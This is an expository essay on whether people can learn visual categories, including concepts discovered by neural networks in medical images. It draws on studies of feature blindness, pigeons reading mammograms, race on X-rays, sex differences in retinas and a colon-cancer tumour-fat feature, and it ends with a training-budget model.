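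Categories that depend on several features are not always hard to learn. In an information-integration task, people have to combine features that have no common unit, and the best rule is difficult to put into words. For example, a patch of stripes might belong to category A if its stripes are steeply tilted for their width. On a graph of tilt against width, the two categories form long, parallel, diagonal clouds.

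Suppose two categories of image form parallel diagonal clouds when plotted by tilt and width. Each cloud has a standard deviation of 3 along its length and 1 across it, and the centres are 4 apart, measured across the clouds. Someone who combines the two features perfectly gets about 98% right, while someone who uses only one gets about 74%. With enough practice and prompt feedback, people can learn to combine them, often without being able to explain how. The reweighting model predicts this, because a weighted sum of the two features separates the categories. No weighted sum works for parity, where the category depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even. This difference matters more than the number of features involved.

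Ashby and Maddox (2005), in *Human category learning*, review evidence that people learn categories in very different ways, depending on how the categories are built. They and others explain this with two learning systems, one that tests rules a person can state and another that gradually links images to responses. In their later review, *Human category learning 2.0* (2011), they write that the field's main goal in the 1990s and early 2000s was to show that people have more than one such system.

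Much of the evidence comes from experiments that change the feedback learners get. Delaying it by even a few seconds impairs information-integration learning. *When more is less* (Maddox, Love and colleagues, 2008) compared telling people only whether they were right with also telling them the correct category. The fuller feedback helped people learn categories with a rule they could state, but hindered information-integration learning.

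The two-system theory is disputed. An early experiment found that people learned information-integration categories better by practising with feedback than by studying labelled examples, but the choice of method made little difference for rule-based categories. When other researchers removed incidental differences between the two tasks, feedback was better for both. The advice for trainers is much the same under either theory. People should answer first and learn the result at once. Hospital work rarely allows this, because radiologists may not learn the outcome until months or years after the scan.

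### Patterns that a neural network learned and people did not

In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) gave people and neural networks the same five categories to learn, so guessing would be correct 20% of the time. Each image contained 30 to 55 coloured patches arranged in five bars that formed a figure.

In the first experiments, participants could identify the category from either the shape of the figure or a second feature. Depending on the version, the second feature was the position and colour of one patch, the colour of one bar, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure. Each version had 25 participants, who did 300 training trials. Test images that contained only the second feature showed whether anyone had learned it.

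People relied on shape. When only the patch, the bar or the patch size was available, they scored between 18% and 24%, no better than guessing. This was true even when shape predicted the correct answer for only 80% of the training images and the other feature predicted it for all of them. The exception was the colour of the whole figure, which about half the participants used while the others used shape, but almost nobody learned both. The networks relied more on the other feature than on shape, especially when it was the better predictor.

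Malhotra and colleagues then removed the shape, so people had to use the other feature. Ten people trained on each feature for 500 trials. They saw each image for one second and were told the right answer after a mistake.

| Only feature that gave the category away | People's accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 98.7% |
| Average size of the patches | 52.4% |
| Colour of one bar | 21.5% |
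| Position and colour of one patch | 17.5% |

The networks learned all four. People could see the features, since participants in a pilot study remembered the position of a single patch and pointed to it in the next image. In a final experiment, Malhotra and colleagues told people what kind of feature to look for, showed them two marked examples, tripled the viewing time and raised the bonus. The groups learning the bar and the patch were still at chance after 300 or 500 trials (the paper gives both figures).

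Early vision can't explain this failure, and a weak signal can't either, because the feature indicated the correct category every time. People also had enough examples. Besides the telltale bar, an image has up to four other bar colours that could be the clue. If the computer drew those at random from the 15 remaining colours, a learner with perfect memory who compared four images from one category would have a wrong candidate left only about one time in 18. With five categories, seeing four images from each takes about 20 trials.

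Malhotra and colleagues attribute this failure to the load on memory. To find the right colour, a person has to remember five colours from each image and compare them with those in earlier images from the same category, with images from four other categories appearing in between. Networks of this kind don't have this limit, and can even learn to sort more than a million pictures of random static into 1,000 arbitrary categories.

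The experiment had only ten people per group, and its 500 trials were less practice than most of Hegdé's successful learners needed. Malhotra and colleagues think some people might have switched to using patch size with much more training. Although participants knew what kind of feature to look for, nobody gave them the key, such as "red bar means category 1". A list matching the five colours to their categories would probably have made the bar task easy, just as a one-minute instruction sheet helped novices sort chicks. The experiment shows what people fail to discover from labelled images, but they might learn some of those distinctions if given the key.

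### Pigeons and breast cancer

Animals are useful for testing the effects of long training because they will practise every day for months without verbal instruction. Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images*, trained pigeons to peck one of two coloured buttons when they saw a medical image, and gave them food for correct choices. The researchers then tested the birds on new images and rewarded every answer, so that the birds could not learn from the test.

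| Task | Birds | Different training images | Days of training | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign or malignant breast tissue under the microscope, in colour | 4 | 24 at each magnification | 20 at the first magnification | 87% | 85% |
| Mammogram with or without specks of calcium | 4 | 20 | 40 | 83–84% | 69–72% |
| Benign or malignant mass on a mammogram | 4 | 20 | 80 | 71–74% | 44–50% |

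The birds learned to recognise cancer in tissue and could do so on new slides. They also learned to find calcium specks, though they did less well on new images. But they only memorised the masses. After about 9,600 trials, they had seen each of the 20 masses about 480 times, yet they did no better than chance on new ones. One bird never got above chance even on the familiar images.

Levenson and colleagues suggest that the features distinguishing the masses are extremely subtle and that even trained radiologists find the task hard. But the experiment can't show that pigeons are unable to learn the difference, because the birds saw only ten masses of each kind, far too few for a learner that averages examples to pick up a weak signal. Another 80 days with the same 20 images would not have helped, because those images don't show how other masses vary. The birds needed few examples to learn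 the tissue slides because the difference there was obvious.

People had a better chance to learn a similar task, because Hegdé's learners practised on up to 60 times as many different images as each pigeon. They got better at telling cancers from benign findings, but the cancers were easy ones and included calcium specks. It is still unclear whether people could learn the difference for masses as subtle as those the pigeons saw. The same doubt applies to the subtlest lung tumours, which were also rare in the novices' training.

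### Race on X-rays

The most striking gap between people and models is in identifying a patient's race from medical images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social rather than a biological category. On chest X-rays, the networks reached an AUC of about 0.98, equivalent to a d' of about 2.9, and 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied training images.

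Gichoya and colleagues could not find what the networks used to identify patients' race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' recorded diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together gave about 0.65. Hiding the brightest parts of the image, including much of the bone, made little difference. One-ninth of the X-ray was usually almost as informative as the whole.

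The networks could also detect the signal in severely degraded images. They still did well after a filter had removed so much coarse structure that the team's radiologists could not tell the picture was an X-ray. The AUC stayed above 0.95 when the images were shrunk to 160 by 160 pixels, and it was better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels.

Models also pick up information about race when they are trained for other tasks. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same research, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) froze a network trained to detect disease and trained only a new final layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86. The same method gave an AUC of 0.83 with a network trained to recognise individual patients.

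An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues, using 1,296 X-rays from another hospital, found an AUC of only 0.66. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the way Jabbour's team adapted a model from other collections lowered its score. Gichoya's team saw its own AUC fall to 0.75 after training on a set with an equal distribution of diseases, perhaps because disease carried some of the signal or because the set was smaller.

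Gichoya and colleagues write that experts generally cannot see race in medical images, but their main experiments do not test this. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does. Three radiologists with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging judged the sex, age and race of patients from 480 chest X-rays. They were fairly good at sex, much worse at age, and barely above chance at race. The researchers also fitted a simple classifier to the internal signals of a model that had never received these demographic labels during its main training. It identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78.

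Yang and colleagues deliberately gave the radiologists no practice at identifying race from X-rays, to avoid a training effect, and no study seems to have trained people to do it. The result therefore shows that years of reading X-rays do not teach people to see race in them, just as merely seeing birds taught students little about telling the species apart. It doesn't show whether training on several hundred labelled cases would work.

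If people failed to learn this distinction, the models' results would make some explanations less likely. The signal is strong, at least for a network, so a shortage of cases would probably not be the main obstacle. The signal does not depend entirely on fine detail, because networks can still detect it in small images. It is also present in most parts of the X-ray, so learners would not need an arrow to find it. It is still unknown whether the networks use a texture that people can't distinguish, a combination of features that people would not discover, or something that anyone could see after enough practice.

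Age would be a better choice than race for the experiment, because teaching radiologists to read race would have no obvious medical use and could bias their diagnoses. Exact age labels and large collections of images are available, and the model that Yang and colleagues tested was much better at judging age than the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.94 for identifying patients aged 18 to 40. If novices trained on a thousand labelled chest X-rays came close to that figure, the radiologists' poor scores would seem to come from a lack of practice. If the novices stayed near their starting level, researchers could test them on pairs of X-rays side by side, or give them the model's measurements as an extra feature, to find out where the information was lost.

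## How far do these results carry over to concepts found by machines?

At least two research teams have taught people a visual distinction that came from a neural network. Both teams put the distinction into words before teaching it, so neither study tests whether people can learn such a concept from labelled images alone.

### Men's and women's retinas

Eye doctors can't tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but neural networks can. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to do this on about 3,300 photographs of healthy eyes and tried to find out which features it used. They then taught what they found to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had never worked with such photographs.

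The researchers studied heat maps of the regions that most affected the network's answer, mainly the blood vessels and the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They also studied photographs that a program had altered until the network rated them as more male or more female. The more male versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper disc. They used these pictures to list 14 measurable differences between the sexes, such as a darker ring around the disc in men. Nine of the 14 held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those nine held up again in another 400.

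The second check mattered because differences that pass a significance test in a small sample tend to be exaggerated. In the first 100 photographs, men's and women's eyes differed by 1.07 standard deviations in the number of vessel branches, but in the next 400 they differed by only 0.27. The difference in optic disc area fell from 0.71 to 0.12 and was no longer significant. Without the second check, the researchers might have taught people to look at disc size.

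Training took about 15 minutes. People saw a short illustrated presentation of the differences between male and female eyes, then chose the male eye in each of 50 pairs, seeing the right answer after each choice. They also judged 100 pairs before training and 100 afterwards, both without feedback.

| | Before | During training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
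| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups started at chance and improved by about 14 points. Delavari and colleagues do not explain why people did better during training than afterwards. The training pairs may have been clearer examples, or accuracy may have fallen once the feedback stopped. Delavari and colleagues report no later test, so we don't know how long the skill lasted.

When people choose between two images, their share of right answers equals the AUC, as long as they don't favour one side. The learners' 66% therefore corresponds to an AUC of 0.66, or a d' of about 0.58. The network they learned from had an AUC of 0.66 on photographs from a public collection and 0.73 on photographs from a Vancouver hospital. Delavari and colleagues take the match between the learners' AUC and the network's 0.66 as a sign that people may have learned everything the researchers had extracted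 from the network.

A rough calculation supports them. The size of each difference, in standard deviations, is the d' of a reader who relied on that difference alone. The five differences that held up range from 0.19 to 0.30. If they were independent, a reader who combined them perfectly would have a d' of 0.55 and get 65% of pairs right. Three of the five describe how long and branched the vessels are, so they overlap, and the figure is probably closer to 62%. The learners did at least as well as the named differences allowed, so the teaching material, rather than their perception, probably limited them.

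Networks trained on much larger collections do far better, with an AUC of 0.93 after about 174,000 photographs and 0.97 after 1.8 million. These correspond to a d' of 2.1 and 2.7, so the learners had about a quarter of the skill of the best networks. Predictions from measurements that eye doctors can name are more accurate than the learners' but less accurate than these networks'. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* cites an AUC of 0.78 in young adults for a combination of such measurements, including vessel angles and the colour around the disc. Delavari and colleagues point out that the study behind this figure tested about 40 measurements on one set of photographs without correcting for the number of tests, so some of its findings may be flukes.

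The result is broadly what we would expect from the human training data. The averaging learner described earlier would get only about 58% correct after 50 pairs with a signal of 0.55 spread over 20 features, so the way the photographs were presented probably helped more than the practice. The differences are also matters of degree, like the signs of a fatty liver, and the final skill was modest. Showing the photographs in pairs made the task easier because people could compare two rings directly instead of remembering how dark a ring usually is. With a d' of 0.58, an unbiased person who saw one photograph at a time would be right about 61% of the time.

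Delavari and colleagues left out all diseased eyes, so the learners might also have needed new lessons to judge those. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy* (2025) describes a network that predicts sex from the retinas of people with diabetic eye disease, and suggests that these retinas may differ between the sexes in ways that healthy ones do not.

### Tumour cells beside fat

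The other concept comes from colon cancer. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network on slides from 3,652 patients to predict who would die of the disease. It predicted death within five years with an AUC of 0.70 in one group of new patients and 0.69 in another. Known signs, such as how far the tumour had spread, explained only 18% of the variation in its risk scores.

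To find out what else the network used, the researchers sorted small squares of tissue into 200 groups, using a second network that measures how alike two images look. How much of each group appeared in a patient's slides explained 73% to 80% of the variation in the risk scores, and ten of the groups explained about 60%. Three pathologists then described samples from those ten. The group most strongly linked to high risk, which the researchers named the tumour adipose feature, contained small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat.

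Five people then judged whether each of 200 squares showed the feature. The three non-pathologists got 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5% right, and the two pathologists got 87.0% and 90.5%. If half the squares showed the feature and nobody favoured either answer, these scores correspond to a d' between 2.3 and 3.4. The right answers presumably came from the machine's own grouping, so the scores measure agreement with the machine, not whether the feature matters to patients.

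*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested whether pathologists could learn to score a feature found by a neural network. Two gut specialists, with 8 and 12 years' experience, studied and discussed example squares, then practised on some of their hospital's old cases until they agreed on how to score them. The paper doesn't give the number of practice cases, so the amount of practice can't be compared with that in the other studies. The specialists then worked separately at a microscope to score all the slides from 258 patients in Monza, Italy. The network had been trained on patients in Graz, Austria.

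The two specialists scored the feature as none, one spot, several spots or widespread, and gave the same score in 72% of cases. In 90% of cases, they agreed on whether it was widespread. Since they judged it widespread in about a quarter of the patients, they would have agreed on this about 63% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.69.

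Patients with the widespread feature died at 1.87 times the rate of patients without it, after adjustment for cancer stage (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.85). Patients with the feature in one or several spots did no worse than those without it. The pathologists therefore had to judge how much of it there was, and they found this harder to agree on than whether it was widespread.

This is the stronger of the two results, because the concept worked in a different hospital and country and the outcome came from patients' records. But only two people learned it, both were authors of the paper, and they settled their disagreements before the analysis. *Learning from deep learning* (2023), which Google partly funded, claims that nobody had previously shown doctors learning a new sign of a patient's prognosis from a machine-learning model.

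The feature was not as new as this suggests, because another group of pathologists had noticed, without a neural network, that colorectal cancers do worse when tumour cells touch fat cells directly. They published the idea in 2021, the same year as Wulczyn and colleagues. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* describes the two features as very similar but not identical, and gives the pathologists' rule of looking for at least five tumour cells in direct contact with fat cells. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* compares the features in detail and finds striking similarities.

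The human training data suggest that people would learn this feature quickly, because it is easy to point to, differs in kind from ordinary tumour tissue and can be described briefly. In these respects it is more like the bulging bead of a male chick than the global signal in a mammogram.

### Putting a model's concept into words

Researchers usually describe a machine-found concept by having a computer sort images into groups and asking specialists what the images in each group have in common. In *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery*, two teams of retina specialists independently described groups of scans of eyes with macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Using two teams is a useful precaution because people can find something to say about almost any set of pictures.

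Sometimes no single description fits a group found by a machine. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* used the same kind of grouping to study whether colon cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The group most strongly linked to spread contained inflammatory cells and fat, with occasional tumour cells. The paper warns that such a group may mix several forms of tissue, so no precise definition covers every square.

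A model can also write the descriptions itself. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, start with a model that can describe pictures in words and have it write several descriptions of each image. A second model scores how well each description matches its own image compared with the others in the batch. The score is

R = ln( e^(s/τ) / Σ e^(s′/τ) )

where s is the similarity between the description and its own image, the sum runs over the similarities s′ between the description and every image in the batch (its own included), and τ controls how much small differences count. Suppose there are three images and τ is 0.05. "A brown spot" fits all three equally well, so the fraction in the brackets is one-third and the score is −1.10. "A brown spot with a ragged blue edge" has a similarity of 0.30 to its own image and 0.20 to the others, so the fraction is 0.79 and the score is −0.24. The first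 model then trains on pairs of better and worse descriptions, and the cycle repeats ten times. The process needs no labels and no human judgements.

Xiang and colleagues tested the descriptions by having a simple classifier sort images using only how well each one matched a list of descriptions. It sorted photographs of skin lesions with 79% accuracy, compared with 71% for the best of four earlier methods that use descriptions. Human judges preferred the trained model's descriptions to the untrained model's for 96% of 39 images. They judged how well the descriptions fitted the images, so this result doesn't show that people can learn a category from the descriptions.

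The descriptions also exposed a false clue. In one collection of skin photographs, coloured calibration patches appear alongside harmless lesions, so a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. When Xiang and colleagues removed the training images whose descriptions mentioned patches, the errors that patches caused on malignant lesions fell from 75% to 60%. A trainer who had only a model's labels might have taught doctors to look for the patches, a mistake that reading the descriptions would have prevented.

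The model that scores the descriptions learned to match pictures with text that people had written, so it probably gives low scores to descriptions of differences that nobody writes about. The method may therefore be good at finding familiar words that unexpectedly separate two groups, but poor at finding new concepts for which there are no words.

A good description of a concept can replace much of the practice needed to learn it, as it did in the studies of chick sexing and retinal images, though trainees would still need practice to become fast.

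### Which way the training studies err

Most of the evidence on perceptual training concerns distinctions that experts could already make, such as spotting hip fractures and melanomas. Researchers choose these tasks because doctors can check the answers and patients benefit. The typical success rate in these studies therefore overstates how well people would learn machine-found concepts in general, because some of those may depend on differences that people can't see.

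The two direct tests share this bias to some extent. Delavari and colleagues could test only differences that they had noticed in pictures and could measure. Wulczyn and colleagues chose the tumour adipose feature partly because it looked distinctive, and about 20% of the variation in their network's scores remained unexplained. Discovery methods may add to the bias. Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues report in *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* (2026) that programs that search for unusual features in retinal images currently favour those with strong contrast and a well-defined structure, the features people would also find easiest.

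The two cases show how much this bias can vary. The computer-measured amount of the tumour adipose feature predicted death within five years with an AUC of 0.66 and 0.68, compared with 0.70 and 0.69 for the whole network. A feature that can be named in one phrase therefore captured most of what the network could predict. In the retinal case, the named differences left most of the best networks' skill unexplained. Pathologists may already know much of what such networks use. *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, a study of more than 4,000 patients, found that the high-risk group had more of several signs that pathologists already look for, as well as more tumour cells touching fat.

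These studies may underestimate how well professionals would learn, because students and online workers know less anatomy than doctors and have less reason to try hard. The people who spent nine hours on mammograms in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* earned about £5 an hour. But dropouts and the exclusion of low scorers make the results of several of these studies look better than they were.

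The direct tests suggest that professional experience matters little for this kind of learning. After training, ophthalmologists scored 0.3 points lower than non-experts on the retina pairs, with a standard error of about one point, so the ophthalmologists are unlikely to have an advantage of more than two points. The non-pathologists did at least as well as the pathologists at spotting tumour cells beside fat. Experience presumably matters more where the meaning of a sign depends on other knowledge, such as when an ultrasound machine's gain is too high.

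The courses were short, so the studies underestimate how well people can learn distinctions that take long practice. Chick sexers took years to reach 99% accuracy, and nobody has run a laboratory course that long. The underestimate is small for easy distinctions, because most of the gain comes in the first few hundred cases. We can't tell how large it is for a global signal. Radiologists had a d' of about 0.2 on images taken years before a cancer became visible, which suggests a low ceiling, but they had rarely had feedback on such images.

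There are also good reasons to think the results carry over. Novices who learned from patients' outcomes alone improved a little on mammograms with nothing to find, and many chick sexers could not say what they saw. People can evidently learn a visual concept without first having it described, although they learn more slowly that way.

A model can also make a concept much easier to learn than it would be from outcomes. Suppose a trainer wants people to discover from slides and survival records alone that tumour cells beside fat are dangerous. The feature predicts death with a d' of only about 0.6, because many patients without it die and many with it live. With 20 features to consider, the averaging learner would need about 470 slides in each category. If a model first picks out squares that do and do not show the feature, d' rises to about 2.5, and the same learner needs about 27 of each.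 The network needed thousands of patients to find the concept. People don't have to repeat that work, but they inherit any mistakes in the model's grouping.

### A learning budget

How many machine-found concepts a professional could learn depends on how long each takes to learn and to keep up. Suppose a doctor has T hours a year for this kind of training, each course takes c hours, and each learned concept needs u hours of refresher practice a year. With N concepts already learned, refreshers take uN hours, and the remaining T − uN hours pay for (T − uN)/c new courses a year. Starting from none, the number after t years is

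N = (T/u) × (1 − e^(−ut/c))

However short the courses are, N can never exceed T/u, because at that point refreshers take up all the time.

The table assumes that T is 50 hours, about an hour a week. The easy concept is a localised one, such as a fracture, learned from 1,000 labelled cases at just under four seconds each. For its upkeep, the table assumes ten cases a month, the number that kept trainees' skill with elbow X-rays steady, at 15 seconds each. The figures for learning the diffuse concept come from the mammogram training, which took nine hours at five seconds a case. No one knows its upkeep, so the table uses two guesses. The lower is 340 cases a month, the rate at which the American radiologists in the 2019 study read mammograms. There is some basis for using a reading rate: *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* reports that radiologists'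 skill with first impressions follows the number of cases they read each year rather than their years of experience. The higher is a one-hour session every week, because the novices' gain had disappeared after seven to ten days.

| | Easy, localised concept | Diffuse concept, lower upkeep | Diffuse concept, higher upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 1,000 cases, 1 hour | 6,470 cases, 9 hours | 6,470 cases, 9 hours |
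| Likely gain | from chance to a d' of 1.35 or more | d' up by about 0.1 | d' up by about 0.1 |
| Upkeep per year | 120 cases, 0.5 hours | 4,080 cases, 5.7 hours | 37,440 cases, 52 hours |
| Concepts after 1 year | 39 | 4 | about 1 |
| Concepts after 5 years | 92 | 8 | about 1 |

These figures cover only time. No study here taught anyone dozens of machine-found concepts, and similar concepts might interfere with each other. But one image can show several concepts, so refreshers might take less time than estimated in the table.

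For the easy concept, changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters over five years:

- If each case takes 15 seconds, the course takes about four hours and the total falls from 92 to 45.
- If the doctor has only 25 hours a year, the total falls to 46.
- If upkeep takes an hour a year instead of half an hour, the total falls to 50.
- If the skill needs no upkeep, the total rises to 250.

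Moving from an easy concept to a diffuse one has a much larger effect, mostly because of upkeep. A nine-hour course with the easy concept's upkeep would still allow 24 concepts after five years, but a one-hour course with the lower of the two upkeep guesses for the diffuse concept would allow about nine. The budget therefore depends most on how often people must practise recognising a weak signal to retain the skill, which is also its least certain number.

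A written description would help more in the first year than in later ones. If a 15-minute lesson replaced the hour of practice, the doctor could learn 86 easy concepts in the first year instead of 39. The limit would still be 100 concepts unless the description also reduced the time spent on upkeep, which it might, since people can reread a sentence in a few seconds.

The supply of reliable labels is a separate limit. The easy concept needs perhaps 500 different images, each shown twice. A model that can recognise the concept can find these images in any large archive. Even if only one image in 20 shows the concept, 5,000 images would contain 250 examples.

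Teaching a diffuse signal that only later outcomes can confirm takes far more images, perhaps the 3,900 per category estimated earlier for early signs of breast cancer. If one woman in a hundred develops cancer within a few years, and each of those women contributes one early image, the trainer needs the records of 390,000 women and years of follow-up. A small hospital could not supply them, but a national screening programme might.

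A trainer could try to avoid this by using a strong model to choose the images. Learners would practise on the mammograms that the model rated most and least likely to lead to cancer, which should differ more than mammograms from randomly chosen women. The final test would still have to use real outcomes, to show that learners had picked up more than the model's mistakes.
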